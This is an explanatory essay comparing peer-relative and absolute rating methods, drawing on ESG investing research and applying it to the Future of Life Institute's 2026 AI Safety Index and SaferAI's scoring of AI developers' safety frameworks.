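Impact-weighted accounts avoid the need for a limit by converting harms and benefits into money:

impact-weighted profit = profit + value of benefits − cost of harms

The cost of each harm is its quantity times a price, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide times the estimated damage per tonne. Cohen and Serafeim (2020) reported in *How to Measure a Company's Real Impact* that, of nearly 1,700 companies that made a profit in 2018 (before interest, tax and depreciation), about 15% would have lost all of it if they had to pay for the environmental damage from their operations. About 32% would have lost at least a quarter.

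An investor can compare such figures across industries, and they don't depend on how peers perform, but they change with the prices assigned to impacts. A hypothetical company with a profit of $100 million and a million tonnes of emissions would keep half its profit at $50 per tonne but lose $100 million at $200 per tonne. Accountants also need data on quantities, which many companies do not publish. For a rare disaster, they would have to estimate a probability too.

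The 2018 figures cover damage from operations, so they leave out the illness and deaths that cigarettes cause among smokers. Accountants who included products would have to put a price on those deaths. They could then offset that amount with wages, taxes and charitable donations, and a company could show a net benefit if they priced each life low enough.

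## When ranking companies against their peers is justified

An investor who refuses to own any oil company gives oil companies no reason to behave better, because none of them can win the investor back. Economists have based a case for best-in-class investing partly on this point. It is a fairly strong case for treating companies in the same industry differently, but it depends less on ranking them than one might expect.

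### Rewarding reform in a harmful industry

In *Socially Responsible Divestment*, Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2024) model a polluting company whose manager can take a "corrective action" that reduces the harm the company does but also lowers its value. One large investor cares about both profits and harm. The other investors are small, care only about profits and dislike risk.

If the large investor stays away, the other investors have to hold all the shares. They bear more risk, so they pay less for each share. The company then raises less money and grows less, which limits the harm it does, but it has no reason to reform. The large investor could instead promise to buy more shares if the company takes the corrective action, so that reform would raise the share price, which the manager cares about. But the reformed company would then grow and do its remaining harm on a larger scale.

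A simplified version of the tradeoff fits in one line. Suppose the investor's money makes the company bigger by a fraction *g*. Total harm falls only if reform cuts the harm per unit of output by more than

*g* / (1 + *g*)

If the company ends up 10% bigger, reform has to cut the harm per unit by more than 9% for total harm to fall. If it ends up 50% bigger, the cut has to be more than a third. Edmans and colleagues find a similar threshold in their full model. They suggest that exclusion may be right for controversial weapons, which are hard to make less harmful, and conditional investment for fossil fuel companies, which can develop clean energy.

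The result depends on the investor being big enough to move the share price and able to keep a promise to buy if the company reforms. Once the company has reformed, an investor who cares only about harm would rather not buy, because buying helps the company grow. The manager can foresee this and doesn't reform. An investor who also wants profits has a selfish reason to buy, so the promise is more believable, and the company can end up doing less harm than if the investor cared only about harm.

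The investor also has to know whether the company has reformed. If ratings are noisy, the investor must offer a bigger reward to get the same effort, and exclusion becomes more attractive. Edmans and colleagues qualify this apparent case for better ratings in a revised version of the paper, where they find that more disclosure can backfire. Share prices then reflect the costs of reform more fully, so managers have less reason to reform.

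This is probably the best argument for best-in-class investing, but the model contains only one polluting company, so there is no other company to rank it against. In an earlier abstract, Edmans and colleagues define a best-in-class company as one that "has taken a corrective action". If ten companies took the action, an investor could reward all ten, even if some did better than others. This is an absolute standard, although a different one may suit each industry.

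The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has a "Sustainability Improvers" label for funds holding assets that aren't sustainable yet but could credibly become so. According to Powell (2026), in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, the fund must measure these assets against a standard that is "absolute (as opposed to relative)", so a company doesn't qualify just by being the cleanest in a dirty industry.

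### When polluters have to pay more for money

Excluding polluters could also make them dirtier by raising their cost of capital (the return that investors and lenders demand). In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2024) point out that cleaner production usually requires new equipment, which costs a lot now and pays off over many years. A higher cost of capital makes distant profits worth less to a company compared with immediate ones, so keeping the old, dirty equipment becomes more attractive.

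An insurer such as Travelers has hardly any emissions left to cut, however cheaply it can borrow. Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emitted about 1,000 times as much carbon per dollar of revenue in 2021. It had invested in cleaner methods, which cut its emissions per ton of cement from 0.84 tons in 2016 to 0.77 in 2019. If it lost those gains, its emissions would rise by about a million tons a year, or 30 times Travelers' total emissions.

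To test the idea, Hartzmark and Shue sorted companies into fifths by their greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue. They then measured how emissions changed after the cost of capital changed for any reason. When the cost of capital rose by one percentage point, companies in the dirtiest fifth emitted 6.2 more tons per million dollars of revenue. This is only about half a percent of what they already emitted, but more than the cleanest fifth's average of 5 tons. The cleanest companies barely reacted. Hartzmark and Shue assume that companies respond to investors' disapproval as they do to other causes of expensive capital, and the estimates apply to sustainable investing only if that is true.

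They also note that a large enough increase would shrink a polluting company, reducing its total emissions even as it emitted more per dollar of revenue. How much it shrinks depends on whether its customers can go elsewhere. According to Powell, the 2026 version of the paper compares two strategies in an imaginary economy with one dirty and one clean company, each with $35 billion in sales. Both strategies make capital one percentage point more expensive for the dirty company than for the clean one.

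| Strategy | Can customers switch to the clean company? | Change in total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the dirty industry | Hardly, as with cement and software | +83,720 tonnes |
| Favour the cleaner company within an industry | Easily, as with two cement makers | −18,326 tonnes |

Rough arithmetic explains the first figure. Emitting 5 more tonnes per million dollars of sales adds 175,000 tonnes to the dirty company's emissions, while a 0.2% fall in its output removes only about 92,000. Within an industry, customers leave the dirty company more readily, so its lost output cuts emissions by more than its dirtier production adds.

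All this matters only if investors can noticeably change companies' cost of capital, and economists' estimates of that effect differ by a factor of more than 200. Powell cites a model by Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen in which avoiding polluters raises their cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. In contrast, *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) finds that since 2016 the cost of capital companies perceive has been about one percentage point higher for the more polluting ones. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, whether investors exclude polluters or hold the best of them hardly affects emissions.

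Like the argument about reform, this one supports comparing cement makers with each other, because one can replace another. An investor could also make that comparison using a fixed limit on emissions per ton of cement. A ranking is another way to find the cleaner producer, but it always puts some producer ahead of the others, even if all of them pollute heavily.

### Filtering out conditions that everyone shares

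A different argument for ranking comes from economists who study how employers should pay workers. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compare paying workers for what they produce with paying a prize to whoever produces more. In their basic model, each worker's output is

output = skill + luck

Workers choose how much to invest in their skill, and the employer sees only the output. If the employer pays each worker the full value of the output, workers invest until one more unit of skill costs them as much as it is worth. In a contest between two workers of equal ability, they invest until

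cost of one more unit of skill = (winner's prize − loser's prize) × increase in the chance of winning

The employer can set the gap between the prizes so that both schemes give the same result. For example, if a unit of output is worth $10 and one more unit of skill raises the chance of winning by 2 percentage points, the gap should be $500, since 500 × 0.02 = 10.

Lazear and Rosen show that comparing each worker with a fixed standard works as well as ranking workers against each other in a contest, as long as the employer chooses the reward to suit the standard. A contest is better when it is cheaper to see who did more than to measure how much each did. They think this is why salespeople earn commission while executives compete for promotion. The equivalence holds for workers who don't mind risk, and the model also assumes that the contestants don't communicate or collude.

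In this basic model, each worker's luck is independent. Comparison has a further use when workers share some of their luck, as when a drought hits every farm. Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out in *Prizes and incentives* that pay based on relative performance adjusts automatically to such common changes. It works best when the environment is very uncertain and there are many contestants. Holmstrom also analyses the value of comparing workers in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), and concludes in the abstract of the 1981 working paper that "Competition per se is worthless" and that such comparisons are useful only for extracting information.

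Applied to ratings, the idea is to treat a company's result as the sum of its own effort, the conditions it shares with its peers and its own luck. Subtracting the peers' average gives

difference = (company's effort − peers' average effort) + (company's luck − peers' average luck)

Comparing a company with the average of its peers removes the effect of shared conditions but adds the peers' average luck. If luck is independent and equally variable for each company, a comparison with *n* peers increases the variance due to luck by a fraction 1/*n*, which is 1% with 100 peers and 25% with four. The comparison makes the result less noisy only if the variance due to shared conditions is larger than this increase.

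Subtracting the average also removes the general level of effort. If every company halves its spending on safety, the differences between them may hardly change. An employer who uses this method can still see total output fall, but someone who sees only a ranking can't see a general decline. This is the most serious drawback for a safety rating. Removing the effect of something like the weather does no harm, but the same subtraction can hide carelessness that all the companies share.

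### Who counts as a peer

Raters don't always agree on which companies belong in the same group. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the example of British American Tobacco. The rater Refinitiv compared it with food and beverage companies, while MSCI and S&P both put it in tobacco. Even those two defined the tobacco industry differently. In 2014 S&P's group had nine companies, while MSCI's covered 36 peers.

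Kim and colleagues studied how much such choices contribute to disagreement between raters. They found that MSCI, Refinitiv, S&P and Sustainalytics disagreed about whole industries roughly as much as about single companies. This suggests that the disagreement doesn't come only from random errors about individual companies, which should mostly cancel out in industry averages. Among individual companies, differences in how raters treated industries explained 4.7% of the variation in overall scores and 10% in environmental scores.

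They then ran a simulation on data for which Refinitiv and S&P both provided raw values on the same indicators, which removed differences in coverage and weighting. When the two raters' raw measurements were also close, differences in industry classification and peer groups accounted for about 30% of the remaining disagreement between industry scores, almost eight times as much as measurement did. When the measurements differed substantially, peer groups mattered about half as much as measurement. The simulation fills a gap in the work of Berg and colleagues, who didn't look at peer groups separately.

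A natural experiment supports the simulation. The most widely used industry classification changed in 2014, 2016 and 2018, and raters disagreed more about the affected industries afterwards, though the companies in them had not necessarily done anything differently.

Because the choice of peer group can change a company's rating, a rater needs a way to make that choice. Muck and Schmidl (2026), in *Relative to whom?*, used the same data to recalculate Refinitiv's ratings of US companies in two ways. They first compared each company with its industry, as Refinitiv does, and then with its whole economic sector, which contains several industries. A substantial number of companies got a different rating. On average, companies scored better when their peers were less sustainable, but a particular company's score could rise or fall because Refinitiv's weights also depend on the peer group.

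Muck and Schmidl then sorted the companies' shares by each version of the rating. Under both, low-rated companies earned higher abnormal returns than high-rated ones, which they interpret as compensation for the risk of sustainability problems. The difference was significantly larger when the rating compared companies within sectors rather than narrower peer groups. If their interpretation is right, the narrower comparison lost information about risk, which is evidence against it even for investors who care only about money. The result doesn't show which version better measures harm to the world.

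### Whether ratings change what companies do

Even a crude rating could be useful if companies improved to get a better grade. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010), an early test of this idea, found that companies that received poor environmental ratings went on to improve more than others. Newer studies mostly look at an indirect effect, in which ratings influence investors, who then influence companies.

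Bams and van der Kroft (2026), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, separated what companies promise from what they achieve, using more than 150 measures for 9,130 companies in 77 countries from 2003 to 2022. Policies, targets and reporting went into an "aspiration" score, and outcomes and controversies into a "performance" score. Ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics, S&P and FTSE were closely related to aspirations but only weakly related to performance. Investors who had signed the United Nations' principles for responsible investment increased their holdings by about 4.5% when a company's aspiration score rose by one standard deviation, but didn't react to changes in performance.

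Bams and van der Kroft defend this apparent failure. Among companies that were starting to improve, those with more of these investors later had a lower cost of equity, set more ambitious goals and produced more patents for reducing climate change. Companies with higher aspirations also tended to perform better later. They carried out plans for green investment about three times as fast as plans to cut emissions. Bams and van der Kroft conclude that the promises were mostly genuine. The data are observational, so the results may partly reflect responsible investors choosing companies that would have improved anyway.

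Hartzmark and Shue found less encouraging evidence when they compared MSCI's environmental ratings with companies' emissions per million dollars of revenue. Companies with low emissions got better ratings, and so did companies that had cut theirs by a large percentage, but the size of the cut in tons had no detectable effect. So a company that goes from 5 tons to 4, a 20% cut, would get more credit than one that goes from 1,000 to 900, although the second cut is 100 times as large in tons. Sustainable funds also held less than the market's share of the cleanest fifth of companies in dirty industries. On average, then, these funds were not rewarding the best companies in those industries, even though theory recommends it.

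Companies can also improve a rating without reducing harm. Powell describes Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu's study of 888 deals in which US companies sold polluting plants. The sellers' environmental ratings rose sharply, but the plants polluted as much as before under their new owners.

There is better evidence that pressure from investors works when managers have a personal stake. *Does Money Talk?* (2022) looks at companies after environmental or social scandals. Those with one standard deviation more investors who cared about such issues cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 36.5% more than other companies did, but only if their managers were paid partly in shares. However, the University of Rochester's *When socially responsible investing backfires* (2025) describes a study suggesting that such investors may unintentionally give polluters a reason to delay going green.

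So outside pressure can probably change how companies behave, and companies probably respond to whatever that pressure rewards. None of these studies compares a peer-relative rating with an absolute one, so they don't test whether ranking spurs more improvement than a fixed standard. Lazear and Rosen's model gives no reason to expect that ranking would.

### Which reasons hold for AI developers

The most practical reason for best-in-class ratings is diversification, which mostly doesn't apply to rating AI developers. A pension fund that wants to invest in every industry has to pick some oil companies, so it needs to know which ones are better. Users of an AI scorecard don't need to diversify across industries. A government deciding whether to allow a model's release, for example, can turn down every developer.

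A ranking is useful to people who have to choose within the industry, such as a business that has already decided to buy access to an AI model, or an engineer looking for a job at one of the developers. Customers can also switch between AI developers fairly easily, so by Hartzmark and Shue's logic, moving business to the safer one could reduce risk overall. But the safer developer would then have more money to build more powerful models. If this increased the risk from its work by half, its better practices would have to cut that risk by a third to offset the increase.

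The worry about expensive capital could also apply to AI developers. A developer short of money might cut safety research before anything that brings in revenue. This is a guess, since Hartzmark and Shue's evidence is about greenhouse gases. There is also more reason to think that money itself adds to the risk with AI, because developers spend so much of it on making models more capable.

Peer comparison filters out shared conditions, which makes sense for judging effort. If someone discovers a trick that gets past every developer's safeguards, it would be unfair to mark down one developer for it. But an attack that one of the models made possible can harm people who never used any of them, and the harm is no smaller if the other developers were equally unprepared. A rating of danger to the public therefore has to count weaknesses that all developers share. Peer comparison is also statistically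 weak with only a handful of developers, since one competitor's luck can noticeably move the average.

The small number of developers also makes the choice of peers more important. Suppose a rater covers five developers and gives each a percentile score, the share of competitors it beats. The third-best beats two of four, so it scores 50%. If the rater adds three weaker newcomers, the same developer beats five of seven and its score rises to 71%, even though nobody is any safer.

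A rater also can't count on competition to raise standards. Lazear and Rosen's contestants don't know who their opponents will be, but AI developers know who their competitors are and can see much of what they do. If they all dropped the same safeguard, each would keep its place in the ranking. They could do this without an agreement, as long as each expected the others to follow.

Lazear and Rosen's point about measurement is more convincing. Experts may agree that one developer protects its models against theft better than another without agreeing on how much protection is enough. When nobody can yet define "enough" for a criterion, ranking developers on it is better than not rating them on it, but the top-ranked developer may still not be doing enough.

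The argument from reform also applies to AI developers, and it doesn't depend on ranking them. A large customer could offer its business to any developer that takes a particular safety measure, such as letting outside experts test its models before release, and all of them could qualify. The customer would need a way to check that developers had taken the measure, and would have to choose a measure that reduces the risk by more than the extra business increases it.

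## Does the AI Safety Index grade developers against each other?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI developers on what the institute calls "absolute performance standards". That description is mostly accurate. The summer 2026 edition failed three of nine companies and gave no company more than a C+, which a reviewer grading on a curve would have no reason to do. But the reviewers were largely free to decide what each grade meant, and some of the published reasons compare the companies with one another. The institute also presented the results partly as changes in rank.

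### Five questions for any scorecard

Nobody can hold a real company's conduct still while its competitors improve, so a reader who wants to spot a peer-relative rating has to look for signs that are easier to check. These five questions work for any scorecard:

| Question | Answer for an absolute rating | Answer for a peer-relative rating |
|---|---|---|
| Has the rater written down what each grade requires? | Yes, and one could apply it to a company with no competitors | No, or only in terms of what other companies do |
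| Would a company's grade change if the rater added a worse company? | No | Yes, it would tend to go up |
| Can every company fail? | Yes, and every company can also pass | No, someone always does well |
| Why did the rater choose these indicators? | They matter for safety | They separate the companies |
| Do headlines report the grade or the rank? | The grade | The rank |

The answers can conflict, since a rater could describe every grade clearly but choose only indicators on which companies differ, so that a weakness they all share would never lower anyone's grade. A lenient scorecard, such as one that gives an A to every company with a safety team, can also pass the whole test. Raters don't control the headlines, but they decide what goes at the top of their own announcements, and many people will read no further.

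### How the institute arrives at a grade

The first edition of the index appeared in November 2024 and covered six companies. The fourth, the summer 2026 edition, was published in July and was still the newest on the Future of Life Institute's home page in early December 2026.

For this edition, the institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. They used company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. They put most of the evidence in tables that showed the companies side by side. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies, although not every reviewer graded every domain. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain and did not grade the indicators separately. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged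 the six domains. The letters have their usual American values, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
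| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the institute's tables but a C+ in the text of its report. The C is almost certainly right, because companies seem to get the highest letter whose value their score reaches, and OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would give OpenAI a C+, but it would also raise Anthropic's 2.66 to a B-, and according to the report, no company got more than a C+. The text may be out of date, since OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition.

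### What the grades are supposed to mean

Reviewers received a short description of each grade. The table gives the main points for three of the six domains.

| Grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations", independent review, "no serious harm potential" | "No meaningful safety failures", "negligible harm potential" | "Comprehensive framework" with clear thresholds and "strong accountability" |
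| B | "Robust assessments", "limited external review", serious harms "well-controlled" | "Rare moderate failures", "high robustness" | "Robust framework" with "defined thresholds and oversight", minor gaps |
| C | "Partial assessments", "little external input", serious harms "mostly controlled" | "Occasional moderate failures", "reasonable robustness" | "Basic framework" without clear thresholds or detail on governance |
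| D | "Fragmented assessments", "no external review", serious harms "poorly controlled" | "Frequent safety failures", "weak robustness" | "Weak framework", vague on risks and on how to reduce them |
| F | "No credible assessment", serious harm "uncontrolled" | "Widespread failures", serious harms "uncontrolled" | "No credible framework" |

This is close to what Glaser wanted from a test, a scale with a description at each level. It could be used to grade a developer that had no competitors. "State-of-the-art" is the only term here that clearly depends on other people's work. If researchers invent better ways to test models, a company that keeps using the old ones could lose its A. However, a company with the best tests in the industry still wouldn't get an A if its model could do serious harm.

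The descriptions are also vague. Reviewers had to decide for themselves how much outside testing counts as "little" and which harms are "serious". When a description doesn't settle the matter, it is natural to compare the company with the one in the next column.

Some of the grades are hard to derive from the descriptions. Four companies had no published safety framework (a policy on how the developer will identify and limit catastrophic risks). DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for this, as one would expect, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. The institute explains that reviewers gave these two a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. That may be reasonable, but the descriptions have no rule for counting a safety team as part of a framework.

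Meta's D+ for risk assessment is also odd, because the written standard alone can't explain it. A D is supposed to mean that there was no external review, but Meta had brought in eight outside organisations to test its model or help design its tests. The reviewers may have been thinking of independent checks on Meta's own evaluations, but the three leading companies mostly lacked those too, and they got a C+. The institute's commentary describes Meta as "a step behind" the leaders. This doesn't prove that reviewers graded Meta by its distance from the top, because Meta also had gaps of its own, such as no tests for manipulation.

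### Before and after Mistral joined

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covered eight companies. The latest edition, published in the summer, covered the same eight plus Mistral, which came last. If grades depended on peers, adding Mistral should have raised the other eight companies' grades.

The last two columns of the table show the scores developers would have received under a simple version of MSCI's rescaling, which sets the lowest score in each edition to 0 and the highest to 10.

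| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Winter, rescaled | Summer, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
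| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | 0.0 |

In the rescaled version, Anthropic keeps its 10 and the other seven companies all rise, because the bottom of the range dropped from 0.98 to 0.33. Without Mistral, DeepSeek's decline would still have lowered the bottom to 0.47. Even xAI would have improved, although its actual score fell by almost half. In the institute's actual scores, seven of the eight companies lost points, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. On a strict curve, the average would have stayed about the same.

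So the institute clearly doesn't use a formula like MSCI's, though that was never very likely. The comparison shows much less about whether the reviewers had peers in mind, because too many other things changed at the same time. The reviewers had six months of new evidence, and the institute had added two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use. Two reviewers had left and one had joined. xAI had answered the survey in the past but didn't this time, which may have lowered its transparency score. If Mistral's weak record made the others look slightly better, these changes could easily have hidden the effect.

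The stable scores at the top are also ambiguous. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though a reviewer complained that its retreat from a pledge to pause had undermined every company's framework. The retreat may have had little effect on the grade because Anthropic's main competitors had weakened their pledges too. Or the reviewers may have given more weight to its new commitment to third-party audits, which the institute lists among the company's improvements.

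The institute could fairly easily run a proper test of whether reviewers grade developers against each other. It could give half of the reviewers the full grading sheets and the other half the same sheets without the weakest company, then compare the grades for the rest. The institute would have to do this itself because it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

### Failing grades and what they leave open

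The best evidence that the index is absolute is that three companies failed and none scored above a C+. xAI missed the 0.7 cut-off for a D- by 0.05. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, xAI and DeepSeek would both get a D- and only Mistral would fail, but no rounding rule would give anyone an A. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic also led the summer 2025 edition with a C+, so the top grade has been a C+ three times in a row.

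The grades are lower still for existential safety, which covers a developer's preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute's summary correctly says that no company got more than a C-, but the highest grade in the table is a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. If the index had graded on a curve, Anthropic and OpenAI would have received an A in this domain.

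Even if the top grade is low, however, reviewers may still have compared the companies with each other. A reviewer could grade the best company against a fixed standard and then grade the others by how far they trail it.

Something like this may have happened in existential safety. The institute reports that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy", and that they scored above the rest "only because" they had done more research in related fields and supported outside researchers more. A reviewer could still give credit for this work without comparing companies, because research and support for outside researchers are two of the domain's four indicators. The other two are the company's strategy and the controls it uses to catch misbehaving models internally.

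The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators in a domain, so it is hard to tell what a D+ means. Suppose a reviewer thinks a company deserves a B (3.0) for its research and for its support of outsiders, but an F for its strategy and its internal controls. If all four indicators count equally, the average is 1.5, a D+. If strategy and internal controls make up 80% of the grade, the average is 0.6, an F. The reviewer could defend either weighting, and the company would be equally unprepared in both cases. The reviewers found no explicit strategy at companies with either grade, but someone who sees a D+ next to an F might assume that the first company has at least the beginnings of a plan.

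The institute leaves the weights open so that experts can stress what they consider most critical. It admits that this freedom conflicts with consistency between reviewers. Fixed weights would make the grades easier to interpret, but if the institute chose the wrong weights, every reviewer would repeat the same mistake.

An absolute standard also depends on who applies it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of its reviewers share that concern. A more relaxed panel might have used the same descriptions and given Anthropic a B. The two panels would then disagree about how much safety is enough, even if neither graded on a curve.

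### Choosing the indicators and the companies

The fourth question has the least reassuring answer. In its section on limitations, the institute says that it focused its indicators "where meaningful differences between companies were identifiable". A teacher who wants to rank students would choose exam questions the same way, because a question that everyone gets wrong doesn't help to rank them. But that question may be the most important one for finding out whether the students are competent.

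The institute gives the example of how much a developer spends on protecting its model from theft. This is important, but the index has no indicator for it because companies rarely disclose it. Reviewers instead see how each company assesses the risk that its models could help with cyberattacks. If all nine developers had poor protection against theft, none would lose points for it directly.

The institute's problem here was a lack of information, and it doesn't seem to have been looking for ways to widen the gaps between companies. It kept several indicators on which the companies hardly differ. One covers human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. No company had run such a trial on the model examined for the index. Another covers independent review of safety evaluations, which almost no company had. A rater who only wanted a ranking would have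 dropped these indicators, because they are nearly useless for that purpose.

The institute could also have used the law as a fixed standard. For many indicators, the grading sheets list the relevant provisions of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and of laws in California, New York and Illinois. Under the code, developers should have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions, and the Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028. But the institute showed reviewers these provisions only as context and told them to rely on their own judgment, so meeting or ignoring a legal requirement didn't automatically determine a company's grade.

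There are good reasons for this. Some of the rules weren't in force yet, and the Chinese companies work under a different legal system, which the sheets describe separately. A legal minimum can also be very low. Still, without an outside reference for each grade, reviewers can judge a company only against a few words of description and the eight other companies.

The institute mainly chose companies whose models were among the most capable, using a public leaderboard from April 2026. It also considered whether companies were still investing in new models. It wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why Mistral is on the list. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten.

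If the standard is absolute, this selection doesn't change anyone's grade, but it affects what first place means. Anthropic came first among companies that build some of the world's most powerful AI. A developer that refused to build such a model because it thought the risk too high would probably never make the list. The institute writes that a company's strategy should become more sophisticated as its ambitions grow, which is similar to MSCI's requirement that companies with more exposure show better management. But the institute has no formula for this, so each reviewer had to decide how much more to expect of the companies furthest ahead.

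Mistral thinks the index groups it with the wrong companies. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, the numbers anyone needs to run or modify a model. Mistral's customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and the company argues that a few developers shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

This objection would matter a lot on a peer-relative scale but matters less on an absolute one, because a dangerous model does the same harm whatever its developer's business model. Open weights also don't fully explain Mistral's result. Z.ai releases the weights of its main model too, and it ranked above xAI, which keeps its newest models private. On a benchmark that measures how often models refuse requests they should refuse, Z.ai's model scored highest, at 0.94 out of 1, while Mistral's scored 0.40. Among the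 eight companies with results, Mistral's model had the worst average on all four sets of safety benchmarks. Mistral could reply that its customers are supposed to add the missing safeguards, but then the index would have to check whether they do.

### Grades and ranks in the news

Most of these headlines on the index give the grade, even when they lead with the rank. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) leads with the grade. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* leads with the rank, then adds that no company earned more than a C+. Asianet Newsable did much the same in July 2025. Axios's headline included neither and led with the companies' broken promises.

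Other journalists put a verdict on the whole industry in the headline or opening. Digital Journal ran a story from the news agency AFP as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), although the summary line begins with Anthropic's top place in a "safety ranking". The same story, also carried by eNCA, reports that Meta rose and xAI fell in the ranking before mentioning that no company got an A in any category. In coverage of the winter edition, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) led with the very poor grades for existential safety, and The Independent began with most companies' failure to manage catastrophic risks before reporting who had scored best. The headline of LexisNexis' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* compares the companies with a standard outside the industry.

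These are only a few articles, and other outlets may have done worse. One newsletter shows how easily the rank can overshadow the grade. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. Krishan means this ironically and goes on to describe the industry's failures. But the experts had only given Anthropic the highest grade of nine companies, a C+, so "safest" describes its rank but can be misread as a finding that the company is safe.

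The Future of Life Institute encourages readers to compare developers with each other. The key findings on its web page for the index start with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staying "on top". The page then lists Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place, xAI's fall from fourth to seventh, and Mistral's last place. The finding that existential safety is the weakest domain across the industry is seventh on the list.

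Changes in rank can mislead readers about whether a developer improved, even when the underlying grades are absolute. Alibaba Cloud climbed from eighth place to sixth while its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87. Z.ai stayed in fifth place despite losing about 20% of its score. Meta's rise does reflect a gain of 0.22 points, which would have been enough for fourth place even if no other developer's score had changed.

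In its two-page summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profits over safety. It hopes that making safety practices visible and comparable will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of the companies now answered it, after little interest at first. This is weak evidence that the pressure works, because answering a survey is much easier than making a model safer. The number of companies answering also stayed at five from winter to summer, as Meta started to take part and xAI stopped.

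Reputational pressure doesn't require a ranking either, since anyone can put the scores in order. The institute could keep its grades as they are and open its findings with the level the companies reached. That would also better fit the absolute standard Tegmark wants from governments. He told Kulp that AI should have something like the US Food and Drug Administration, where companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it.

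## How other AI developer scorecards set their scales

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, scores AI developers' safety frameworks from 0 to 100%. In its 2026 study of twelve frameworks, Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that combined the best provision for each criterion from all twelve would have scored only 54%. On a peer-relative scale, Anthropic's framework could have received the top score.

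Most other raters of AI developers also use fixed standards, though they don't all measure the same thing, and one has changed its standard. The exception is AILuminate, a benchmark that sets most of its grades by comparison with existing models.

### Sixty-five criteria from other industries

The twelve companies had kept a promise, made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, to publish a safety framework. SaferAI's researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they derived from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria fall into four groups, and each group makes up a quarter of the total:

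- **Risk identification** covers how the company finds out what could go wrong.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk it accepts, and how it would know that it had reached that level.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards against misuse and measures against losing control of a model.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

A framework can get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

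One criterion is how often the company will test its models for dangerous capabilities. A rater could score a framework on this criterion without reading any of the others. Anthropic got 100% for committing to test both at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power behind its models grew by a set amount. The South Korean company Naver got 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies got 10% or less.

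Two researchers did the first round of scoring for SaferAI, and two more checked that similar wording had received similar scores at different companies. They compared companies only to make sure that all of them faced the same standard. SaferAI also published its reasons for every score, more than 100,000 words, so a company can point to the sentence it objects to. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers work from much shorter descriptions, and their individual grades are confidential.

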